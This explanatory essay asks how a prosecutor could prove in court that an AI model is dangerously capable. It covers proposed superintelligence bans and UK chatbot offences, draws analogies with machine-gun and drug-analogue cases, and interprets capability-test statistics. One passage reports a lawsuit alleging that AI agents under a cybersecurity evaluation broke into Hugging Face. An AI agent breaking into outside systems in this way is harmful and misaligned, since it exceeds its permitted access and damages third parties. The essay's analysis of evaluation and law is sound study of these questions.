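# Proving in a Criminal Trial That an AI Model Is Dangerously Capable

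## What would a prosecutor have to prove about an AI model?

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from training. The developer, the company that trains the model and decides on its release, runs text and other data through it while an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Engineers don't write the abilities in by hand, so even the developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. A structured test of this kind is called a capability assessment. It measures what the model can do, which may differ from what it usually does for users and from any harm it has caused.

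Developers and government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test AI models for dangerous capabilities. So far the results have mostly informed decisions about when and how to release a model. Under some legislators' proposals, building or releasing a model could be a crime because of what the model can do, even if it has harmed no one and caused no damage. The prosecutor would have to prove that the model has a dangerous capability, and most of the proof would have to come from tests.

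### What proof means in a criminal trial

Every crime has elements, the facts that the prosecution must prove for a conviction. In English law, the elements of theft are roughly that the accused took property, that it belonged to someone else, that the taking was dishonest and that the accused meant to keep it. The last two concern the accused's state of mind, and most serious crimes have at least one element like that.

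The US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of every element of a crime. Judges in England now usually tell jurors that they must be sure of guilt. Courts have been reluctant to attach a percentage to either standard, but both are far stricter than the civil standard, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Jurors who put the chance that a model has some dangerous ability at 70 percent could find against its developer in a civil suit that depended on that ability. In a criminal trial where the ability was an element of the crime, their doubt about it would require them to acquit, however strong the rest of the case.

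The jury decides whether the prosecution has proved the elements of the crime. Before that, the judge makes two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is admissibility, which is whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence. The second is sufficiency, which is whether a reasonable jury could convict on the evidence admitted.

Suppose a laboratory ran a hacking test on a model many times and the model succeeded once. A judge might well admit the result because it is relevant and the laboratory is competent, but could still find the case insufficient if the statute required a model "able" to hack and nothing else showed that the one success was more than a fluke. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), American courts ask whether any rational jury could have found every element proved beyond reasonable doubt, reading the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. English judges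 apply a similar test under *R v Galbraith* (1981). A judge can also exclude a result that looks overwhelming because the method seems unreliable. If that result is the only proof of the capability, the case then fails for insufficient evidence as well.

### Four ways to define the crime

A legislature worried about dangerous AI can punish people for what a model can do, what it outputs, what they made it for, or the harm it caused. Real proposals mix these a good deal, but each requires different evidence, so a prosecutor with plenty of evidence for one may have none for another.

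The most ambitious attempt to punish capability itself is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence: a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and a system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

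The definition changed between the announcement and the bill. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The difference would matter in court, because a model that equals skilled people at a great many tasks but beats them at fewer than half fits the announced definition and falls outside the first definition in the bill. The phrase about easy modification, which would let a prosecutor rely on tests of an altered version of the model, does not appear in Stan's account of the bill text.

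The bill would ban both superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. A prosecution of an existing company would most likely start with the precursor ban. Reason's critical opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text as introduced. The bill lists six such traits, beginning with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, including inside their own company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

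Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models, citing the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". That is a fair criticism of the bill's drafting, but a press release would be weak evidence at trial. A prosecutor would need something more like the estimate that METR, a non-profit evaluator, published in November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed since an earlier period, and put most of that speed-up down to the company's use of AI in its own research and development. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether such a model has "greatly" accelerated AI research, but argues that the word "automate" settles the matter. It may not, since a model can automate many steps of a process while people remain in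 charge of the whole. Two experts could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the prosecution had proved the element.

A case based on a trait not on the list would be even harder to prove. The prosecutor would presumably have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the trait "could lead to" superintelligence, which is a forecast.

According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law generally means that the accused knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove both that the model had the trait and that the accused was aware of a serious risk that it did.

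One part of the bill avoids nearly all of this. It would pause work on advanced systems until a new federal department has staff and rules. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and a prosecutor could estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. But the count is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

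Amendment 422D to the UK's Crime and Policing Bill took the second approach and focused on outputs. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on online safety, proposed making it a crime to build a chatbot, or provide one to others in any way, if it "produces content" that promotes terrorist offences or real-world violence, offers tactics or target selection for them, threatens national security, or encourages activity that threatens public safety. The maximum sentence was five years. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a republished record of House of Lords proceedings, contains the amendment's full wording.

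To prove that a model produced an output, a prosecutor needs a transcript and someone who can vouch for it. Kidron cited a report by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers got help with planning shootings from eight of the ten chatbots they tested. She told the Lords that "the capability is the same and the risk is real", but the offence she proposed did not depend on capability. The supplier of a model that has absorbed everything needed to plan an attack, but reliably refuses to share it, commits no offence under this part of 422D. The same supplier might commit a serious offence under a law about what the model can do. The wording on outputs also sets no minimum rate, so, read literally, a chatbot that gives such advice once in ten million conversations "produces" it.

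De Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that peers passed the amendment in March 2026 by 203 votes to 148. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the offences "would criminalise individuals without requiring intent or knowledge". He was right that the main offence has no mental element on its face, which would have made a prosecutor's work much easier. The amendment also created separate offences of supplying a chatbot without a risk assessment for such content and of failing to act on a risk the provider had identified. Those offences concern the provider's own conduct, and the company's files would supply much of the evidence.

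The House of Commons rejected the chatbot offences on 14 April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). Two days later, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on a group of amendments (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The government preferred to let ministers extend the Online Safety Act, a regulatory law, to AI-generated content. The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

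A law can also depend on what the makers intended. The UK's offences on image generators made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images work this way, and the evidence would include the choice of training data, the advertising and the makers' messages to one another. An intent test is poorly suited to the models that worry Sanders and Casar, because their developers build them to do almost anything and hardly any set out to make a weapon.

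The remaining option is to base the offence on harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have put forward a bill on hacking by AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks on their own. Under a law that requires an actual intrusion, the prosecutor must prove the break-in, trace it to the agent and then connect it to the accused. Once the break-in is traced to the agent, there is little need to argue about whether the model was capable of it. But such a law applies only after the damage is done. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that he fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and a trial afterwards is not much use to people who share that fear. This is the main reason for wanting a capability offence, and why its supporters would accept the harder job of proof.

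### An invented offence, taken apart

The definitions of superintelligence are so broad that an argument about evidence soon turns into an argument about words. A narrower crime is easier to examine. Suppose that a legislature made it an offence to deploy a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without step-by-step human help. The wording is invented and comes from no statute or bill. Call it the example offence. Its elements would be something like these:

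- The accused deployed the model. For a public release this is easy, but the prosecution must also show that the model its experts tested was the one that people could use. The deployed configuration, meaning the model as released with its safeguards, tools and settings, may behave quite differently from a version that someone altered for testing.
- The model was able both to find flaws and to exploit them. These are separate skills. Spotting a mistake in a program is often a long way from using it to take control of a machine.
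- The flaws were unknown. If the model had read about a flaw in its training data, its success proves memory and little else, so the prosecutor has to rule that out.
- The systems were well defended. A jury would need some standard for this, and the defence will say that a test system with no security staff watching it does not qualify.
- The model needed no step-by-step human help. Somebody always sets up the test, writes the instructions and supplies the tools, and at some point that becomes help.

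The wording contains no explicit requirement about the accused's state of mind. An American prosecutor might still have to prove some guilty knowledge, because federal courts usually presume that Congress meant to require it even where a criminal statute does not mention it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a case about an unregistered machine gun, the Supreme Court required proof that the accused knew his rifle had the features that made it a machine gun.

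Most of the difficulty comes from the word "able", because the offence does not specify how often the model has to succeed, after how many attempts, or with how much preparation by its testers.

### The tests a prosecutor could use

Capability assessments come in several main kinds. In a benchmark, the tester gives the model a fixed set of questions or problems and counts the correct answers. In an agentic test, the tester gives the model tools and a goal inside an isolated computer system and records whether it reaches the goal. In red-teaming, human experts, sometimes helped by other AI models, look for dangerous behaviour without a fixed script. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than with only their other resources, usually by giving the model to one group and withholding it from another. In a safeguard test, testers try to get past the protections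 the developer has added.

For the example offence, an agentic test is the most direct evidence of the element, and a multiple-choice benchmark on computer security is probably the weakest. An uplift study would measure how much the model helps a person, whereas the offence concerns what the model does without a person guiding it.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

No developer is known to have stood trial anywhere for what its model can do. The closest thing to a criminal case is an investigation in Florida, where prosecutors have issued criminal subpoenas to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes the investigation, which concerns whether the company is criminally liable for information that a gunman obtained from the chatbot when planning an attack at Florida State University. James Uthmeier, the state's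 attorney general, said that if the bot were a person, "they'd be charged with a principal in first degree murder". A principal in Florida law includes someone who helps or encourages another person to commit the crime. Because this theory is about the chatbot's outputs and the deaths that followed, prosecutors would need to prove what ChatGPT told the gunman and somehow attribute it to the company. General tests of the model would be background at most.

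The other live cases are civil. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, also brought a civil suit in 2026. Such suits can bring out documents and test results that would interest a prosecutor, but a win for the plaintiffs would not show that the same evidence could support a conviction.

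The two best-known state laws on advanced AI also carry civil rather than criminal penalties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer breaks these laws by failing to publish its plan, follow it or report incidents, but not simply by releasing a very capable model.

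Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the federal ban was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A private member's bill in Britain would also ban superintelligence, and the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might even attract some Republicans. A prosecutor would want that bill to define "recursive self-improvement". The current federal bill uses the term once and doesn't define it, according to Reason.

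## Do criminal courts already decide what a thing can do?

American juries already decide whether an object has a dangerous capability, and on that basis they convict people who have hurt nobody. The best-developed cases concern machine guns. The prosecutor has to prove what a particular rifle can do, usually by calling a government expert who has fired it, and the defence challenges the expert's test.

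### What makes a rifle a machine gun

Federal law defines a machine gun as any weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" more than one round automatically, without manual reloading, by "a single function of the trigger." The core of the definition dates from 1934.

A weapon can qualify as a machine gun in three ways, and each needs different proof. If it "shoots" automatically now, a test-firing can show that. If it "is designed to shoot" automatically, it qualifies even when it is broken, and the evidence is its construction. If it can't fire automatically now but someone could "readily" restore it to do so, it also qualifies, and the experts argue about how much work the restoration would take. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), an appeals court ruled that a gun qualified when restoring it would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine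 shop. In *United States v. TRW Rifle* (2006), another appeals court ruled the same way on a gun that needed two hours of work with ordinary tools and some welding.

The example offence has only the word "able" to cover all of this. A prosecutor could read it as what the model does on the day of release, or as what it would do once somebody had removed its safeguards. The sponsors' summary of the Sanders bill came closer to the gun law by referring to systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned abilities. That phrase is wider than the gun law's "restored", which suggests bringing back something the weapon once had. "Restored" would arguably cover removing a model's safeguards, but it would not cover training the model in a skill it never had.

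Courts also hold prosecutors to the exact wording of a statute. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court considered bump stocks, attachments that use a semi-automatic rifle's recoil to bump the trigger against the shooter's finger, letting the rifle fire at close to a machine gun's rate. The Court held that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the trigger still functions once for every shot. Congress had defined machine guns by their mechanism, so a device that got much the same result by a different mechanism fell outside the definition. A developer charged with the example offence might similarly argue that its model never worked "without step-by-step human help", because the developer required a person to approve each of the model's actions.

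### The rifle that jammed

In *United States of America v. David Olofson*, Judge Manion (2009) described the facts for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin. David Olofson advertised a Colt AR-15 rifle at a petrol station in New Berlin, Wisconsin, and Robert Kiernicki rang about it. That rifle was no longer available, but Olofson agreed to order and assemble another. In the meantime, he lent Kiernicki an AR-15 four times, with hundreds of rounds of ammunition.

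An ordinary AR-15 fires once for each pull of the trigger. This one had a trigger, hammer, disconnector and selector switch from an M-16, the military rifle that can fire automatically. The switch had positions marked "fire" and "safety" and a third that was unmarked. On 13 July 2006, Olofson told Kiernicki that the unmarked position would fire a three-round burst and that the gun would then jam. Kiernicki tried it at a shooting range the same day. The gun fired three or four rounds and jammed, several times, until someone called the police about automatic gunfire.

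The government's expert first tested the unmarked setting with military-grade ammunition, and the rifle fired one round. He later switched to civilian ammunition and held the trigger down, and the rifle fired all 20 rounds in it. He also emptied two 20-round magazines in bursts of five or ten by pressing, holding and releasing the trigger. He told the jury that the rifle was meant to fire like this. In his view, the cause was not "hammer-follow", a fault in which the hammer fails to catch and follows the bolt forward, sometimes setting off the next round.

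The jury convicted Olofson of knowingly transferring a machine gun, and the judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison. He appealed on five grounds and lost on all of them.

One ground concerned the meaning of "automatically". Olofson had wanted the judge to tell the jury that an automatic weapon keeps firing until the shooter releases the trigger or the ammunition runs out. On that definition Kiernicki's bursts might not have counted, since they ended in a jam. The appeals court consulted dictionaries from the 1930s and concluded that a gun fires automatically when a self-acting mechanism produces the extra shots, regardless of why it stops. Marquette Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week* remarks that it is hard to see why the law should distinguish guns that fire until they are empty from guns that fire until they jam. The court added that an ordinary person could understand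 the word "automatically", so the law was not unconstitutionally vague.

But the court left the defence one good argument, that the gun fired more than once because of "a mishap rather than from a regular self-acting mechanism". Olofson's own expert, Len Savage, told the jury about the supposed malfunction, and the jury evidently didn't believe him. A developer whose model had broken into a test system three times in hundreds of attempts would surely also argue that these were accidents and no sign of a settled ability. The government could answer Olofson by repeating the result and naming the M-16 parts that helped cause it. A prosecutor in an AI case could repeat the test but would struggle to identify the part of the model that helped cause the result.

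Savage had not heard the government's expert testify, because the trial judge kept him out of the courtroom. A federal rule lets either side have witnesses excluded so that they can't hear one another testify, unless a witness's presence is essential to a party's case. The appeals court accepted that it "might have been helpful or desirable" for Savage to listen, but held that Olofson had not shown it was essential, since Savage had already seen the other expert's reports and Olofson's lawyer could ask him to assume any new facts that came out. Reports on one rifle are short, but a defence expert in an AI case might have to respond to testimony about prompts, tools and scoring decisions that the written report barely covered. The defence lawyer would need to explain this gap in detail when asking for the exception.

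Olofson also asked for four sets of documents from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF): its procedures for testing AR-15s, its correspondence with the manufacturer about M-16 parts, records of changes in how it registered such rifles, and records of its refusals to register them. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the prosecution must disclose evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment. The trial judge refused the whole request on the first day of the trial.

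Olofson's argument about the procedures was reasonable. If the ATF's own rules did not allow a change of ammunition, the expert might have manipulated the second test to reverse the result of the first. Manion answered that the statute does not require compliance with ATF procedures. It also does not require a gun to fire any particular grade of ammunition, or to fire automatically the first time anyone tries. Even if the expert broke the agency's rules, the gun still fired 20 rounds from one pull of the trigger. The documents might have helped to discredit the expert, but Olofson's lawyer had already questioned him at length about procedures and ammunition, and he had admitted that the first test failed.

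The correspondence included a 1983 letter that the trial judge had read privately and sealed. The appeals court unsealed it. In it, the ATF warned the manufacturer that certain M-16 parts might let an AR-15 fire automatically even without an automatic sear, a part that helps to control automatic fire. The court held that the letter had no bearing on what Olofson knew about his own rifle. In a footnote, it said the letter might have mattered if the government had relied on another part of the definition, which covers combinations of parts. The prosecutor had based the charge on what the rifle did, so evidence about what its parts could do was irrelevant. On the registration records, the court noted that the expert had never claimed that M-16 parts alone made the rifle a machine gun.

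Much of this would help a prosecutor in an AI case. One failed test did not defeat the prosecution, and the expert could change the conditions until the capability appeared. But the evidence went beyond a single successful test. Kiernicki had seen the rifle fire bursts at a range before any government expert handled it, so the test confirmed something that had already happened in ordinary use. The court could also safely be relaxed about the test procedure, because anyone can count 20 rounds. In many capability assessments, the procedure determines what counts as a success, how many attempts the model gets and how much help it has. A court that treated the documents describing that procedure as lightly as it treated the ATF's would withhold much of the information needed to interpret the score.

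### What the accused has to know

The government also had to prove what Olofson knew about the rifle, because of *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police had found an AR-15 in Harold Staples's home. It contained some M-16 parts, and a metal stop meant to prevent automatic fire had been filed away. The rifle fired automatically when government agents tested it, but Staples said it had never done so for him. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that the government had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically, and the jury convicted him.

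The Supreme Court reversed, because the government had to prove that Staples knew the rifle could fire automatically, though not that he knew the law calls such a gun a machine gun. The Court reasoned that Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so having one doesn't give someone reason to suspect that he may be committing a serious crime. It contrasted guns with hand grenades, whose owners should expect them to be regulated. Most AI models are ordinary commercial products with plenty of innocent uses, which puts them closer to Staples's rifle, though prosecutors of a developer would no doubt compare advanced models to grenades.

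In Olofson's case, the proof of knowledge was his own statement. Kiernicki, who had borrowed the gun, testified that Olofson had told him "the three-round burst wouldn't work and that it would jam up". Olofson was warning him about a defect, but the warning also showed that he knew one pull of the trigger released several rounds. A developer's note that a model "only occasionally" completes an attack could likewise help prove that the developer knew the model could complete one.

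The Court in *Staples* also observed that firing a fully automatic weapon immediately shows the owner what it is. A model's developer, by contrast, could watch it write emails and fix software for months without learning whether it could break into a bank's network. Evidence that the developer used the model heavily would therefore prove little about what the developer knew.

### Two molecules that are "substantially similar"

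Machine guns are an easy case in one respect, because people can agree on what they saw, but American drug law has a harder one. Chemists can slightly alter a banned drug to make a new one that isn't on any list, so federal law treats an "analogue" intended for human consumption as if it were the banned drug. To prove that a substance is an analogue, prosecutors generally have to show that its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two most restricted categories. They must also show that its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or greater, or that the accused represented or intended it to have such an effect.

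No instrument measures substantial similarity. Chemists for the two sides may agree on every atom in both molecules and still disagree about whether the difference matters, and the jury has to choose between them. Effects can be even harder to compare, because new street drugs have rarely been tested in controlled trials on people. Experts instead reason from the drug's structure, laboratory tests on receptors and animal experiments. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over the drug alpha-ethyltryptamine after finding that scientists could not agree even on a method for judging structural similarity. Most courts have since rejected challenges of that kind and left the dispute to juries.

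*McFadden v. United States* (2015) dealt with the accused's state of mind. Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", powders with stimulant effects, and the trial judge had told the jury roughly that it was enough if he knew the powders acted like a controlled drug. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove more. It had to show either that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the structure and effects that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the analogue law. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the error had affected the verdict.

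The drug cases are probably a better guide than *Olofson* to a trial under the Sanders bill. Whether a model can "greatly accelerate" AI research is a matter of degree, as similarity is in the drug cases. Decades of analogue prosecutions suggest that courts can apply such an element, but also that the verdict would depend largely on which expert the jury believed, which is an uncomfortable basis for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under *McFadden*'s reasoning, a developer that knew its model helped with research, but honestly did not know that it helped greatly, would have a defence worth raising.

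### The UK's crimes for image generators

The two closest existing crimes that deal with AI tools themselves are in the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. One concerns child sexual abuse images and the other fake intimate images.

In England and Wales, section 72 of the Act makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for "facilitating the creation of" them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. Equivalent sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

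The wording concerns what the thing is for, so it corresponds to "designed to shoot" and has no equivalent of "shoots". Read literally, it would cover a model trained on abuse images even if the model produced only blurs, but not a general image model that could produce such images but that nobody made or adapted for the purpose. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery, for example by training them on large collections of it or on the likeness of a particular child. It cites a web page that linked to models built around 128 named victims. In a case like that, testing the model would mainly confirm what the training files and labels already showed.

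The Act is harsher than *Staples* on knowledge because it puts the burden of proof on the accused. Someone charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. The offence did not take effect when the Act became law. Section 255 lets a minister set the start date, and as of July 2026 the official text still listed the offence as not in force.

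The offence on intimate images has been in force since 29 June 2026. Under section 99 of the Act, a person commits it by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The test is whether "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider the thing to be for that use, so the prosecutor does not have to prove what the maker privately intended. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) gives the government's aim as banning "nudification tools".

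Capability could be one of the circumstances the jury considers here. If an app undresses people in photographs very well and does little else, a jury can infer that this is its purpose. The inference is much weaker for a general model that can do this among thousands of other things. The accused also has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the consent of the person shown, so the court would examine the safeguards and how well the company had tested them.

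A tester who gets a model to produce an abuse image may have committed a crime. In the House of Lords debate of November 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government acknowledged that testers could face prosecution and said that a new defence could help companies "understand the capabilities" of their models. The resulting section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, subject to conditions. It covers testing for purpose, meaning whether technology "may have been made or adapted" to create prohibited material, and testing for capability, meaning "whether it may be used to create" it. The main offence does not require capability.

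The section protects nobody until a minister makes the regulations and authorises the tester. The list of offences it can cover includes the one on child abuse image generators but not the one on making or supplying intimate-image generators. Ministers can change this list. Separate defences already protect the security services, the regulator Ofcom and people investigating crime.

A law against dangerous capability would need something similar if it banned possession, as the Sanders bill would. Otherwise, an evaluator might break the law by holding a copy of a model to find out whether it was illegal. The example offence avoids the problem by applying only to deployment.

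### Where the comparison with a rifle fails

Olofson's case involved a single rifle, which the police took from Kiernicki at the range and the government's expert fired. A model can exist in many copies, and the developer may change the instructions, tools and safeguards around it weekly. The two sides could therefore argue for days at trial about which deployed configuration the charge refers to.

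The rifle's function was also narrow. It either fires more than once on a single pull of the trigger or it doesn't, and an examiner can test that at any shooting range. By contrast, a model's ability to break into well-defended systems depends on which systems, and success against twenty of them doesn't guarantee success against the next. Ordinary language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a test one day and fail the same test the next, even if nothing has changed.

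Olofson's rifle fired 20 rounds instead of one with different ammunition, and nobody thought the mechanism was in the cartridges. But testers who want an AI model's best performance may give it specialist hacking tools, hints and hundreds of attempts, or train it further. The defence can then argue, sometimes correctly, that part of the ability came from the testers.

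## What does a test result show about what a model can do?

Suppose a developer stands trial for the example offence of deploying a model able to break into well-defended computer systems by itself. In what we will call the example test, the prosecution's expert had the model try to break into a collection of test systems. It succeeded in none of 200 runs with plain prompts, 3 of 200 with added tools, and 40 of 200 after further training. Both the offence and the numbers are invented.

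A juror who hears that a model succeeded in 3 of 200 runs must accept four things before concluding that it is "able to" do what the statute describes. The test systems must resemble the real ones that the statute protects, and 200 runs must be enough to judge what the model would do in thousands. The scorer must have been right to count those three runs as successes, and success at that rate must be what the legislature meant by "able". The expert can testify about the systems, the sample and the scoring, but the meaning of "able" is a question of law. Whether testing the model with tools or further training gives a fair picture of the released model is a separate dispute, which the success rate does not settle.

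### Three successes in 200 runs

Three in 200 is 1.5%. With so few successes, the true rate could easily be higher or lower, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The 95% is not the probability that the defendant is guilty, and a lawyer who lets the jury think it is has misled them.

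A low success rate matters less if the user can keep trying. At 1.5% per attempt, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.985 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 22%, so the chance of at least one success is about 78%. At the two ends of the interval, that chance would be about 27% and 99%. An attacker who can run the model cheaply overnight may not mind that it nearly always fails, unless the failures alert the system's defenders.

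Suppose the statute defined "able" as succeeding in more than 1% of attempts. The example test, with three successes in 200 attempts, seems to meet that standard. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would do at least that well about 32% of the time, which is an obvious basis for reasonable doubt. If the test's success rate held, the expert would need about 2,000 runs to put the whole confidence interval even slightly above 1%.

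The results also don't establish that the tools made the difference, although the defence might say they did, since the model never succeeded without them. If the tools had no effect and the three successes fell at random among all 400 runs, all three would be in the group with tools about one time in eight.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success and none affects another. This assumption is often false in real tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

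The same thing could happen in the example test. The 200 runs might have been ten attempts at each of 20 systems, with all three successes on one system. The model would then have broken into one system out of 20, and the 95% interval for the share of such systems it can break into would run from about 0.1% to 25%. At least one of a hundred more attempts at that system would almost certainly succeed, but a hundred attempts at any of the others might all fail. The figure of 78% could therefore be wrong for every system in the test, so the jury would need the results for each one.

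### What failures leave open

The 200 failures with plain prompts don't show that the model can't do the task. A model with a true success rate of 1.5% would fail 200 times running about 5% of the time, so the usual 95% upper limit after zero successes in 200 runs is about 1.5%. With zero successes, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the model would fail all 200 runs about 82% of the time, but someone who made a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

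More runs would lower the limit but never bring it to zero, and they would give the jury evidence only about the systems, prompts and tools in the test. Testing therefore can't conclusively show that a model lacks a capability. But one verified success proves that the model can do the task, at least on that target and with that set-up.

The defence never has to prove that the model is incapable. It only has to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt, so the difficulty of proving incapability from failed tests helps prosecutors less than it might seem to. A long run of failures may be enough to raise that doubt if "able" means "able to do the task regularly". If it means "able to do the task even once", the failures are close to irrelevant once the jury accepts one success.

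The main dispute would then be whether the success was genuine. A scorer that wrongly passed 1.5% of failed runs would, on average, report three successes in 200 runs from a model that could not do the task. With only three successes, people could read the full record of each run to check whether the flaw had appeared in the model's training data or the model had got the answer some other way.

The records would also bear on the defence that the court left open in Olofson's case, that the result was a mishap. A break-in that takes a dozen steps, each depending on the one before, is much harder to put down to luck than a beginner at darts hitting the bullseye once in 67 throws, especially if the model wrote down what it was trying to do before each step. The three transcripts would probably persuade a jury more than the number of successes alone.

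Tests hard enough for a strong model to fail are also getting expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars. A developer that wanted good evidence of its model's limits might have to pay for similar work.

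### What the tasks stand for

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A written exam on the rules of the road, for example, has poor construct validity as a test of parking. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of language-model benchmarks in 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between tasks and what they are supposed to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. An expert witness who did the same would be open to challenge on cross-examination.

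The example test differs from a real attack in ways that could help either the prosecution or the defence. A test system usually has no staff watching for intruders, and the model may be able to infer from the instructions that there is a flaw to find, an assurance that a real attacker doesn't have. The prosecutor therefore can't assume that a model that passes would succeed outside the laboratory. But the defence can't assume that the laboratory was easier, because a real company may have thousands of machines, old software and passwords that somebody has left on the internet, while the test offers one carefully built target.

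*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but don't measure how much more capable one is than another. A small increase in score could reflect a huge increase in ability, or almost none. If that is right, a rising score can't by itself prove that a model would "greatly accelerate" AI research, in the words of the Sanders bill, or meet any other legal standard that depends on degree. The essay also points out that for some feats, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. A legislature might reasonably set a low bar for "able" in those cases and a higher one elsewhere, but it would have to write that into the law.

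### Success half the time

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI capability, is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. Suppose that METR put one model's horizon at 27 hours. A juror could easily misread this as meaning that the model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours, or that it can work alone for that long.

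To calculate a horizon, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are shorter. It doesn't publish one for 99%, because that would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

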